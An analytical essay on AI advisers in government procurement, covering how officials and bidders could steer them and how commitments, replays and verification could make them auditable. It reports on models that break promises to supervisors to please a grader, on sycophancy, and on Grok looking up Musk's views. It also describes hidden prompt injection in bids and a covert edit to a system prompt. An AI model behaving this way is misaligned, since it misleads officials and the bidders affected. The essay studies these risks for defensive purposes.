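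The percentages leave out refusals (313 from GPT-6.1 Sol and 375 from Grok). The results also depend on the set-up. When the researchers turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo had asked the original question through the interface that software companies use, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer it. A ministry's contractor would normally build its tool on that interface, so the tool might give the official a recommendation that the public app wouldn't.

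The simplest method is to ask again. Suppose the adviser recommends firm C 20% of the time and the official wants C to win. The chance that C fails to come up in five tries is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it comes up at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. She can then keep that answer and delete the rest. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which is reasonable if she starts a new conversation each time and the system keeps no memory of the earlier ones.

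This works for the same reason as rerunning the ministry's draw in private. A temperature close to zero would make the adviser nearly always give the same answer to the same question, but she could still change the wording or the model. Asking three models with four wordings each would give her twelve answers to choose from.

Unfortunately, careful officials also try several prompts. AlgorithmWatch and the German federal guidelines both recommend this, and it is good advice because an official who gets three different answers learns not to rely on any of them. But a dishonest official can follow the advice fully and then report only the answer she likes. If she had to ask exactly five times and could recommend C only if most of the answers did, her chance of success would fall from 67% to about 6%.

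Outsiders rarely see how officials prompt AI advisers. AlgorithmWatch recounts that the British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, after *New Scientist* filed a freedom of information request. In one, Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

### The people the adviser judges

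Bidders can try to steer the adviser by putting instructions in their bids. The model receives the bids in the same text as its own instructions, so it may treat a sentence in a bid as an instruction. A bidder can make such a sentence invisible to human readers but still readable by software.

People have tried this outside procurement. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers, with authors at 14 institutions, that contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents like these, and a ministry can convert bids to plain text and check for anything odd. These measures make the attack less likely to work, but neither is certain to stop it.

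Bidders can also influence the adviser without hiding anything. If the ministry uses a model that is on public sale, firm C can run twenty drafts of its bid through the same model and submit the one that scores best. It couldn't test drafts on an official this way. Some of the changes might make the bid better, but others might only match a writing style that the model scores highly.

Hidden text is riskier for a bidder than most other kinds of steering because it leaves evidence in a file with the bidder's name on it, and anyone who keeps the file can find it later. Rehearsing a bid is less risky because a well-rehearsed bid looks like any other good bid.

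Once a firm has passed the checks, the wording of its bid doesn't affect a plain draw. Volunteers can manipulate draws with quotas by giving false answers, but the organisers at least know which answers the software uses.

### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to think, which researchers call sycophancy. It probably arises partly because people give high ratings to answers they agree with, and developers train models on those ratings. In 2025 Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

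Sycophancy affects political answers too. In an MIT study of the 2024 American election, described in Fortune (2025), models changed their answers to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat". Those models are now old, and the users had stated their views.

A newer test covered users who announced nothing about themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports on 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races who asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 elections. They asked each question twice with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

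Asking twice in each setting was important because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, which is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

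These effects are small and the analysis is preliminary, but individual answers can shift much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory, rated 0, and an answer recommending the Democratic candidate with memory on, rated −3.

At the ministry, sycophancy would tend to add to whatever influence the official is already under. If firm C has won her over, an adviser that remembers her earlier conversations may lean towards C as well, and she may take this for independent confirmation. By persuading her, firm C would have steered the adviser too. This could happen even if she is honest and unaware that she has a preference. A fair coin would not add to C's influence in this way, because its odds don't depend on who tosses it.

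### Aims that nobody wrote down

A model may also learn an aim that its developer didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on computer code. A model that aims to do what the developer wants and one that aims for a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

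Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders valued, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

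Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Among copies taken from a late stage of training, the one that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the one that had learned that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For copies from an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two stages.

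The researchers found a similar trend in trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leaders. When the documents instead set users against leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. A finished adviser that compares bids might behave better. But they also cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. For example, a check on Claude Opus 4.8 detected some internal awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

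An unintended aim is like the bias in the 60% coin, which favours one side although nobody put it there for that purpose. It becomes a way to steer the adviser only when someone can influence what the model treats as its grader's preferences. In the experiment, training on documents was enough to do this. But each copy was trained on roughly 9,000 documents with no ordinary text mixed in, so someone who planted pages on the web could expect a far weaker effect.

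Grok 4 provided a simpler example in July 2025. xAI found that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company (quoted in Willison 2025). xAI had not instructed it to do this. The system prompt required sources representing all parties on contentious subjects, as The Decoder notes, so a reader of the prompt would have expected the opposite. While this lasted, Musk might have been able to change some of Grok's answers just by posting an opinion. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that required independent analysis.

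### One adviser for every ministry

Capturing a shared adviser can be worth the effort when capturing a hundred separate officials would not be. A shared adviser can also do harm when nobody has captured it, because it gives every user the same errors.

Suppose 50 ministries each choose between firms A and B, whose bids are equally good. Each ministry has its own official, who picks the firm she slightly prefers 60% of the time. If half the officials prefer A and half prefer B, their preferences cancel out and A wins about 25 contracts. If all 50 instead follow the same AI adviser, which recommends A 60% of the time, A can expect 30 contracts. If the ministries lower the adviser's temperature enough to make its answers consistent, A wins all 50.

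The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can be harmful even when it is better than the alternatives. In their model, firms hire from the same group of candidates, and each ranks them with either a common algorithm or its own less accurate evaluators. Each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the others do, yet the firms together may hire worse employees than if none had adopted it. This can happen because a second firm with its own evaluators independently judges the candidates the first firm passed over, while a second firm using the common algorithm repeats the first firm's mistakes.

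In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anybody by itself. If one ministry rejects firm B because of a quirk in its software, B can apply to another. But if every ministry uses the same software, the quirk shuts B out everywhere, which they consider a serious moral problem. They discuss randomness as a remedy. If each ministry held its own draw, B would have a separate chance at each one.

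Buying advisers from several suppliers may help less than one would hope. Convovo's two models disagreed about nearly every election, but on other questions different models give the same answer. AlgorithmWatch cites the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the rates and found that several chatbots proposed the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. Nobody has proved that officials got the formula from a chatbot, but if they had consulted three to be safe, they might have mistaken the agreement for good evidence.

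### Human advisers are steerable too

Comparing AI advisers only with lotteries would be unfair, because the ministry's usual alternative is an official, whom bidders can also influence. AlgorithmWatch itself stresses that bias and hidden influence in government are much older than chatbots. If a ministry rejects an AI adviser because someone could steer it, it may end up relying on a person who is more easily influenced.

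Steering an AI adviser differs from bribing an official in more than scale. A bribe takes money and at least two people, either of whom may talk. In May 2025 a single xAI employee changed Grok's public answers by editing a prompt. People noticed because the same subject kept appearing in the answers. If the edit had only changed which of several close bids Grok recommended, people would have had little reason to look for it.

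A ministry can make such an edit harder by requiring several people to approve it, but xAI already had a review process and its employee got around it.

An AI adviser is clearly easier to inspect than a human official. The *Times* could ask Grok the same 41 questions under old and new instructions. An investigator can also remove one sentence from the prompt, run the case again many times and count how often the recommendation changes. Nobody can return an official to the state she was in last May and ask her to judge the bids again without the job offer. Even if she wants to be honest, she may not know whether the offer affected her.

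To reproduce the AI's advice, an investigator needs the same model, the full system prompt, the official's question and the bids. If the contractor has replaced the model or kept no copy of the prompt, the adviser may be harder to investigate than the official, who can be questioned under oath.

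## How far steered AI advice moves the people who receive it

A bidder who steers the ministry's AI adviser gains nothing if the official ignores its advice. Researchers have measured how much people follow such advice by deliberately biasing a model or by giving professionals wrong answers to see who notices.

### Biased models and the public

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a public decision. In it, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, played a mayor with money left to spend. Each participant divided the money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, discussed the division with a chatbot in at least three messages, and then made a final division. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and each participant was randomly given a neutral version, one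 secretly instructed to be liberal, or one secretly instructed to be conservative.

Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7% of the budget and welfare by 2.7%. They gave the money to veterans (5.5%) and public safety (3.0%). Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6% from public safety and added 5.0% to education and 3.4% to welfare. In both groups, a short chat moved about 8% of the budget away from the priorities people usually associate with the participants' party. The differences from people who used the neutral version were clearest for education and veterans' services among Democrats, and for education and public safety among Republicans.

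The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative version, for example, talked more about security. An adviser could favour firm C in the same way, without saying anything false, by dwelling on reliability when C is reliable but expensive.

Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also measured how long such effects last. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. On average across the set-ups tested, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position on a 100-point scale than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers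 contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A small, freely available model gained about three points when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which is far larger, so a contractor wouldn't need a big laboratory's budget to get the same effect.

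More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive set-ups moved people by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate. But the false claims may not be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Fact-checking might therefore do little against an adviser that uses only true, well-chosen facts.

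A biased AI system can shift people's views even when they haven't asked it for advice. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public issues while a biased system suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the system's position, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it occurred even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. An official who uses AI only to draft her report on the bids could be influenced in the same way.

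### Automation bias

Officials often want an answer more than a discussion, and they may accept one too easily. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a bad suggestion, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the adviser's summary left out firm C's past overruns and the official therefore never looked for any, she would make an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission.

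The best evidence on people who do this kind of work comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 45 difficult questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply but don't decide applications. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

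Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly 18.5% of the time, compared with 38% for the control group on the same questions. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% without help to about 30% with a wrong suggestion.

Yet even the caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored eight percentage points higher overall than the control group. A ministry could therefore install an adviser that someone steers in a few valuable cases, see its officials' average accuracy rise, and conclude that nothing was wrong.

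A good record can make people more likely to follow steered advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among the most experienced. An owner who steered an adviser only on the largest contracts would likewise benefit from the trust it had earned on the others.

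Kahn and colleagues found a weaker effect. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when an AI recommendation was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the others, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Participants could check the answer by eye using a guide to the aircraft's features, whereas an official comparing two long bids can't check so easily.

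### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice they should take, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues found that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds analysed. The cadets wrongly followed the AI in only 4% of these rounds, and the public in 9%. The cadets' training may have made them harder to mislead, but they were no more willing than the public to accept good advice.

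In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct got only 65% of the hard questions right, though they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. Doctors have shown a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

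Under-use of AI advice is a useful protection only if officials ignore mainly the bad advice. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with its quality. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, which is practically zero. They were missing the benefit of good suggestions while still following many bad ones.

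### Warnings, knowledge and second opinions

In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who had talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but they seemed to shift as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't assign people at random to notice the bias, and the groups were small.

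Knowing more about AI may help a little. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on some of Fisher and colleagues' measures, but not on most. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and made fewer errors, but AI background did not predict errors once Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group participants belonged to. Military training or the selection of cadets could explain the difference instead. Explanations from the AI are not a reliable remedy either, because they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

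Feedback has worked better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right model was no more persuasive.

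The ministry will rarely get this kind of feedback. It can find out whether firm C did a bad job, but not whether firm D would have done a better one.

There is less evidence on second opinions. Suppose the official is estimating a fair price for the contract and averages her own figure with the adviser's. Someone who steers the adviser up by €90,000 raises her estimate by €45,000. If she adds an unsteered second adviser and gives all three figures equal weight, her estimate rises by only €30,000. But a steerer who knows about the second adviser can push the first one up by €135,000 and restore the €45,000 increase, so a second opinion is probably safer when the steerer doesn't expect it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out an experiment on this problem, in which participants play city managers and make forecasts with one or two sources of advice. One part compares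 ordinary advice from a main AI adviser with advice adjusted to counteract an outside source.

### From the laboratory to the office

Most participants in the steering experiments were members of the public who spent a single session on a task with no consequences for them. An official who has to defend a contract in court may check the advice more carefully, but she may have 40 other files on her desk, and she will use the same adviser for months. Opinions on a survey scale may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour.

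Studies of professionals at work have found smaller effects, or none. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, describes the impact of risk scores on American judges' bail and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". In one study it covers, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but they would often have made the same decision without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' consultations. The doctors' notes afterwards were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without this help.

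The largest trial with public officials took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive the AI assistant JudgeGPT with specific training, JudgeGPT with general training, or general training alone. Districts with a typical share of judges given JudgeGPT and specific training resolved about 6% more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. They also found little evidence that gender or religious bias increased in the judges' written opinions. In about a fifth of their requests, judges handed over substantial work, such as evaluating a decision or drafting the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

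These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but nobody had tried to steer JudgeGPT, the risk scores or the medical chatbot. The experiments with deliberately steered advice tested members of the public, while those with professionals tested advice containing errors that served no one's interest. Researchers would find it hard to get ethical approval for an experiment that secretly steered real judges. The experiments also left out members of citizens' assemblies.

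### What a human decision-maker adds

Giving a person the final say makes AI advice look fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They found that human review of an algorithm's recommendation narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between machines and human judges. But they measured only how fair the procedure seemed, and a losing bidder would also want to know how often the official overruled bad advice.

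The measured effects suggest that the official would stop some steering, but not all of it. The wrong suggestions in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment roughly halved the caseworkers' accuracy. If we therefore assume that half of all steered recommendations get past the official, firms that capture an adviser break even at 40 cases, up from 20 in the earlier example. If she were as hard to mislead as the cadets, and only 8% got through, they would break even at 250. Even then, an adviser that handles 1,000 cases would be worth capturing. These rates are for mistaken advice, and a steered choice between two close bids would probably be harder to spot.

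People's final decisions also become less independent of each other when they consult the same AI adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions on tasks from 30 areas. The model's advice leaned towards each person's initial inclination, as sycophantic advice does, but still pulled people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. So 50 officials who each have the final say but consult the same adviser are likely to provide less of a check than 50 who decide alone.

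Giving a person the final say therefore reduces the effect of steering an AI adviser, but does not eliminate it. The reduction is larger if the person gets reliable feedback or can easily check the answer, and smaller if the bids are long and similar. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends showing people several options instead of a single recommendation. This might help, but a steered adviser could still choose the options.

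Asking the official to decide before she sees the advice does not by itself keep the advice from swaying her. Participants in the budget and aircraft experiments decided first, and many still changed their minds. But if the ministry records her first choice, it can count how often she switches after reading the advice and see which firms gain.

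## Fixing an AI adviser before the cases arrive

Officials catch only some of the steered advice they receive, so the ministry has reason to make its adviser hard to steer. In a well-run draw, the organisers settle the pool, the matching and the random source before anyone can tell whom these choices will favour, so a friend of firm C has nothing useful to change. The ministry can come close to this with an AI adviser by settling the model, the instructions and the procedure before it knows whose bids they will decide.

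*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method for doing this with government software in general. Its goal is "procedural regularity". An agency should be able to show that it applied the same rule in every case and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. Each decision should also be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party should control any random numbers.

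Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals from those who see a win as a sign of secret work for the United States. The 2012 lottery initially reported incorrect results because of programming errors. The software also took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners, and publishing the code would not have let anyone check the first.

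Kroll and his co-authors propose that the State Department publish commitments to its code and to the applications. These commitments are the fingerprints that bidders can use in a draw. The random numbers would come from a seed, a single number from which software can calculate as many random-looking numbers as it needs. Outside organisations could supply the seed, or applicants could each contribute a few digits. Anyone with the code, the applications and the seed could then repeat the lottery exactly. A language model also uses random numbers to pick its words, so the same method works for an AI adviser.

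### From choosing the model to replaying the run

For the five-bidder contract, the ministry could proceed like this:

1. It chooses one version of a model, together with the temperature and the software that runs it. An official can then no longer read the bids and pick whichever model prefers firm C. Any bias that the developer trained into the model stays in.
2. It publishes the criteria and the instructions it will give the adviser. Firms can object to a line such as "give weight to firms with local offices" before the line costs anyone a contract. But as the Grok episode of July 2025 showed, people may not foresee what a harmless-looking instruction will do.
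3. It publishes a commitment to the model file, the complete prompt and the settings. If the contractor later edits a single word, the fingerprint no longer matches. The contractor could still keep the committed files in a drawer and run something else.
4. It closes submissions and publishes a commitment to each bid, which the bidder can check. A friendly official can no longer let firm C revise its price after seeing the others. Hidden instructions and well-rehearsed bids still get through.
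5. It takes a seed from a public randomness beacon, using a round after the deadline, and runs the adviser once. The seed also decides the order in which the bids appear in the prompt, since somebody would otherwise have to choose it. Web search and memory stay off, because they would add text that nobody had committed to.
6. It immediately publishes a commitment to a log of the bids, the seed and the full answer. Nobody can quietly delete an unwelcome recommendation, although the official may still find reasons not to follow it.
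7. After the award, outsiders replay the run and compare the result with the log. If the bids contain trade secrets, a court or an auditor can do this in private.

An official who wants firm C to win can no longer keep asking until the adviser recommends it, because she gets only one run and can't choose the seed. The beacon round has to come after the bidding deadline because if bidders knew the seed and had the model, firm C could test drafts of its bid under almost the same conditions as the real run.

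The other steps depend on the replay. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association who installed software on the computer that ran its draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. Publishing a fingerprint of the official program would not have stopped him, because his own software was on the machine too.

The biggest gap is that the ministry usually has a good idea of who will bid, even if it fixes everything before it receives the bids. Kroll et al. describe a corrupt tax authority that guesses what certain people's returns will contain and writes its audit rule to catch those people. In the same way, a ministry official could try ten prompts on last year's bids and commit to one that favours firm C. This would work much like rerunning the draw in private, though less reliably, because similar prompts tend to give similar answers and this year's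 bids will differ.

Using one prompt for every maintenance contract over a year makes it harder to steer the advice toward C, since a prompt tuned to help C in one tender may hurt C in another. It would also help if the people who write the criteria had no part in choosing the model.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A replay is convincing only if repeating an honest run gives the same result. In practice, answers vary even when the temperature is zero, although the software then always picks the most probable word and uses no random numbers.

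The variation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for each word.

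According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the order of the arithmetic changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together. The software divides up the arithmetic differently depending on the size of the group, which varies with how busy the server is. If a ministry asks the same question at 9 a.m. and at midnight, the model may therefore compute slightly different numbers. These usually lead to the same word, but if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too.

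The company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

When the company rewrote the relevant software to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewrite also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the repair and 42 with an improved one. A ministry that runs its adviser once per tender would hardly notice the delay, but a company serving millions of users would.

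The repair doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of chip or with a different version of the software. The ministry therefore has to commit to a chip type and software version too, and somebody has to keep a working copy of that setup for as long as a losing bidder can sue. Without exact replays, a contractor whose logged answer doesn't match the replay could blame rounding, and in a close decision rounding might be the real cause.

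### Checking that the promised model ran

Companies often run models for others, and the model they run may differ from the one they advertise. They can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization, but this changes some answers. They can also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which some companies' versions of the Kimi K2 model were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools.

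An outsider who can only ask questions can use a statistical test that compares the wording of many answers from the service with that of many answers from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, reports that one such test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt. In the median case, then, it would miss a real alteration more than a fifth of the time. If the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders have no trusted copy, and the test can only show whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

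A more basic problem is that statistical tests show the ministry how the service usually behaves, while the losing bidders want to know about one particular answer. A contractor could run the right model for every test question and a different one on the day of the tender.

Karvonen and colleagues' method checks the answer itself. The provider and the checker share a seed. For every possible next word, the software adds a random number generated from the seed to the model's score. It then picks the word with the highest total. The checker runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and recalculates the totals. If the provider's word doesn't have the highest total, the checker measures how far it fell short. A small gap may be due to rounding, but a large one suggests that the provider ran something else.

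More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method distinguished a heavily quantized model from the real one almost perfectly after 300 tokens, about the length of a short memo. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of the three models, differences between types of chip hid the smallest changes unless the checker used the same equipment as the provider. The provider does no extra computing, and the checker processes each answer only once, which is much quicker than generating it.

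These figures are averages over many words, so they work well for catching a company that cuts corners everywhere. But a bidder who has bribed the contractor may want to change only the name of the winning firm, so the checker should examine that word separately. If the replay gives firm A by a wide margin and the log shows firm C, the log should fail the check however well the other words match.

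The checker needs the weights, so this method works for models anyone can download but not for a secret commercial model unless the developer cooperates. Kroll and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for rules that have to stay secret. Such a proof can convince people that a committed rule, applied to committed inputs, gives a committed result, without revealing any of the three.

For language models, such proofs are still slow to produce. *From Models to Services* reports that an early system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes per proof on models with as many as 13 billion weights. Each proof covers only one pass through the model, and a model makes roughly one pass for each token it writes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) likewise reports that proofs take minutes per query, and proposes checking a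 few committed parts of the computation instead.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also reduces the computation needed for a proof by checking only a random sample. The provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and rules for choosing words, runs the model as usual, and afterwards proves that the sampled pieces of the computation were done correctly. For a very small model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof takes about 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and anyone can check it in about a hundredth of a second. Song has not yet proved that this fast version fully hides the model's internals.

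A provider that swaps the hidden instructions fails Song's check, which would have caught the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 if xAI had committed to the earlier version. But at the default setting, a provider can replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation and still lets a provider alter nearly 100 words in a 1,000-word report. Song designed the check to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text. The check also doesn't stop a provider from trying different random numbers of its own until it likes the result. For a procurement decision, these gaps matter more than the arithmetic the check samples.

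The last option is secure hardware, meaning chips that sign a statement about which program they ran. Song objects that this works only on certain chips and shifts trust to the manufacturer, whose keys and internal software must be sound. That shift in trust may suit a ministry, since firm C probably has less influence over a foreign chip maker than over a local contractor.

The ministry should probably use a downloadable model if it can find one that is good enough. Any bidder with the right equipment could then replay the run, and nobody would need proofs or special chips.

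### An adviser that gains nothing by steering

Commitments and replays protect the adviser from people who want to change it, but they would also reproduce any unwanted aim the model learned in training. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove one source of such aims. They worry that an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) rewarded for accurate predictions could get more reward by influencing events than by foreseeing them. They had in mind a superintelligent system that might persuade people to release it, but the problem also arises with ordinary forecasts.

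In one experiment, an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a certain company earns 6. If the public sees it, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of 6 plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low. If it predicts 10.5, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would therefore do best by predicting 10.5, which is accurate only because publishing it changes the profit.

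Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random share of occasions, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores it. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

I × S,

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a score that is highest for an honest forecast, such as minus the square of the error. For this company, the oracle's best answer is 6. Swaying investors can't improve its reward, because its reward is zero whenever investors are listening.

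Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nothing were published. In the example, its published prediction would be off by 1.8. People who understand how the public reacts can correct for this, much as the ministry could subtract the €100,000 from the estimate of an adviser with a fixed bias.

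The ministry could ask such an adviser how many days late each firm would finish the work. Before the bids arrive, it decides to hide one in 20 sets of forecasts, picking them at random after the adviser has answered. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* stresses this timing, because a system that could tell which answers would count might behave well only on those. When the forecasts are hidden, the officials choose a firm without them, and the automatic system scores the forecast for that firm once the work is finished.

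This would be slow, because only 50 of 1,000 contracts would produce a score, some of them years later. Each score would cover only the firm that won. The method would also work only for questions with a measurable answer, such as "How late will firm C be?", and not for questions like "Which firm is best?"

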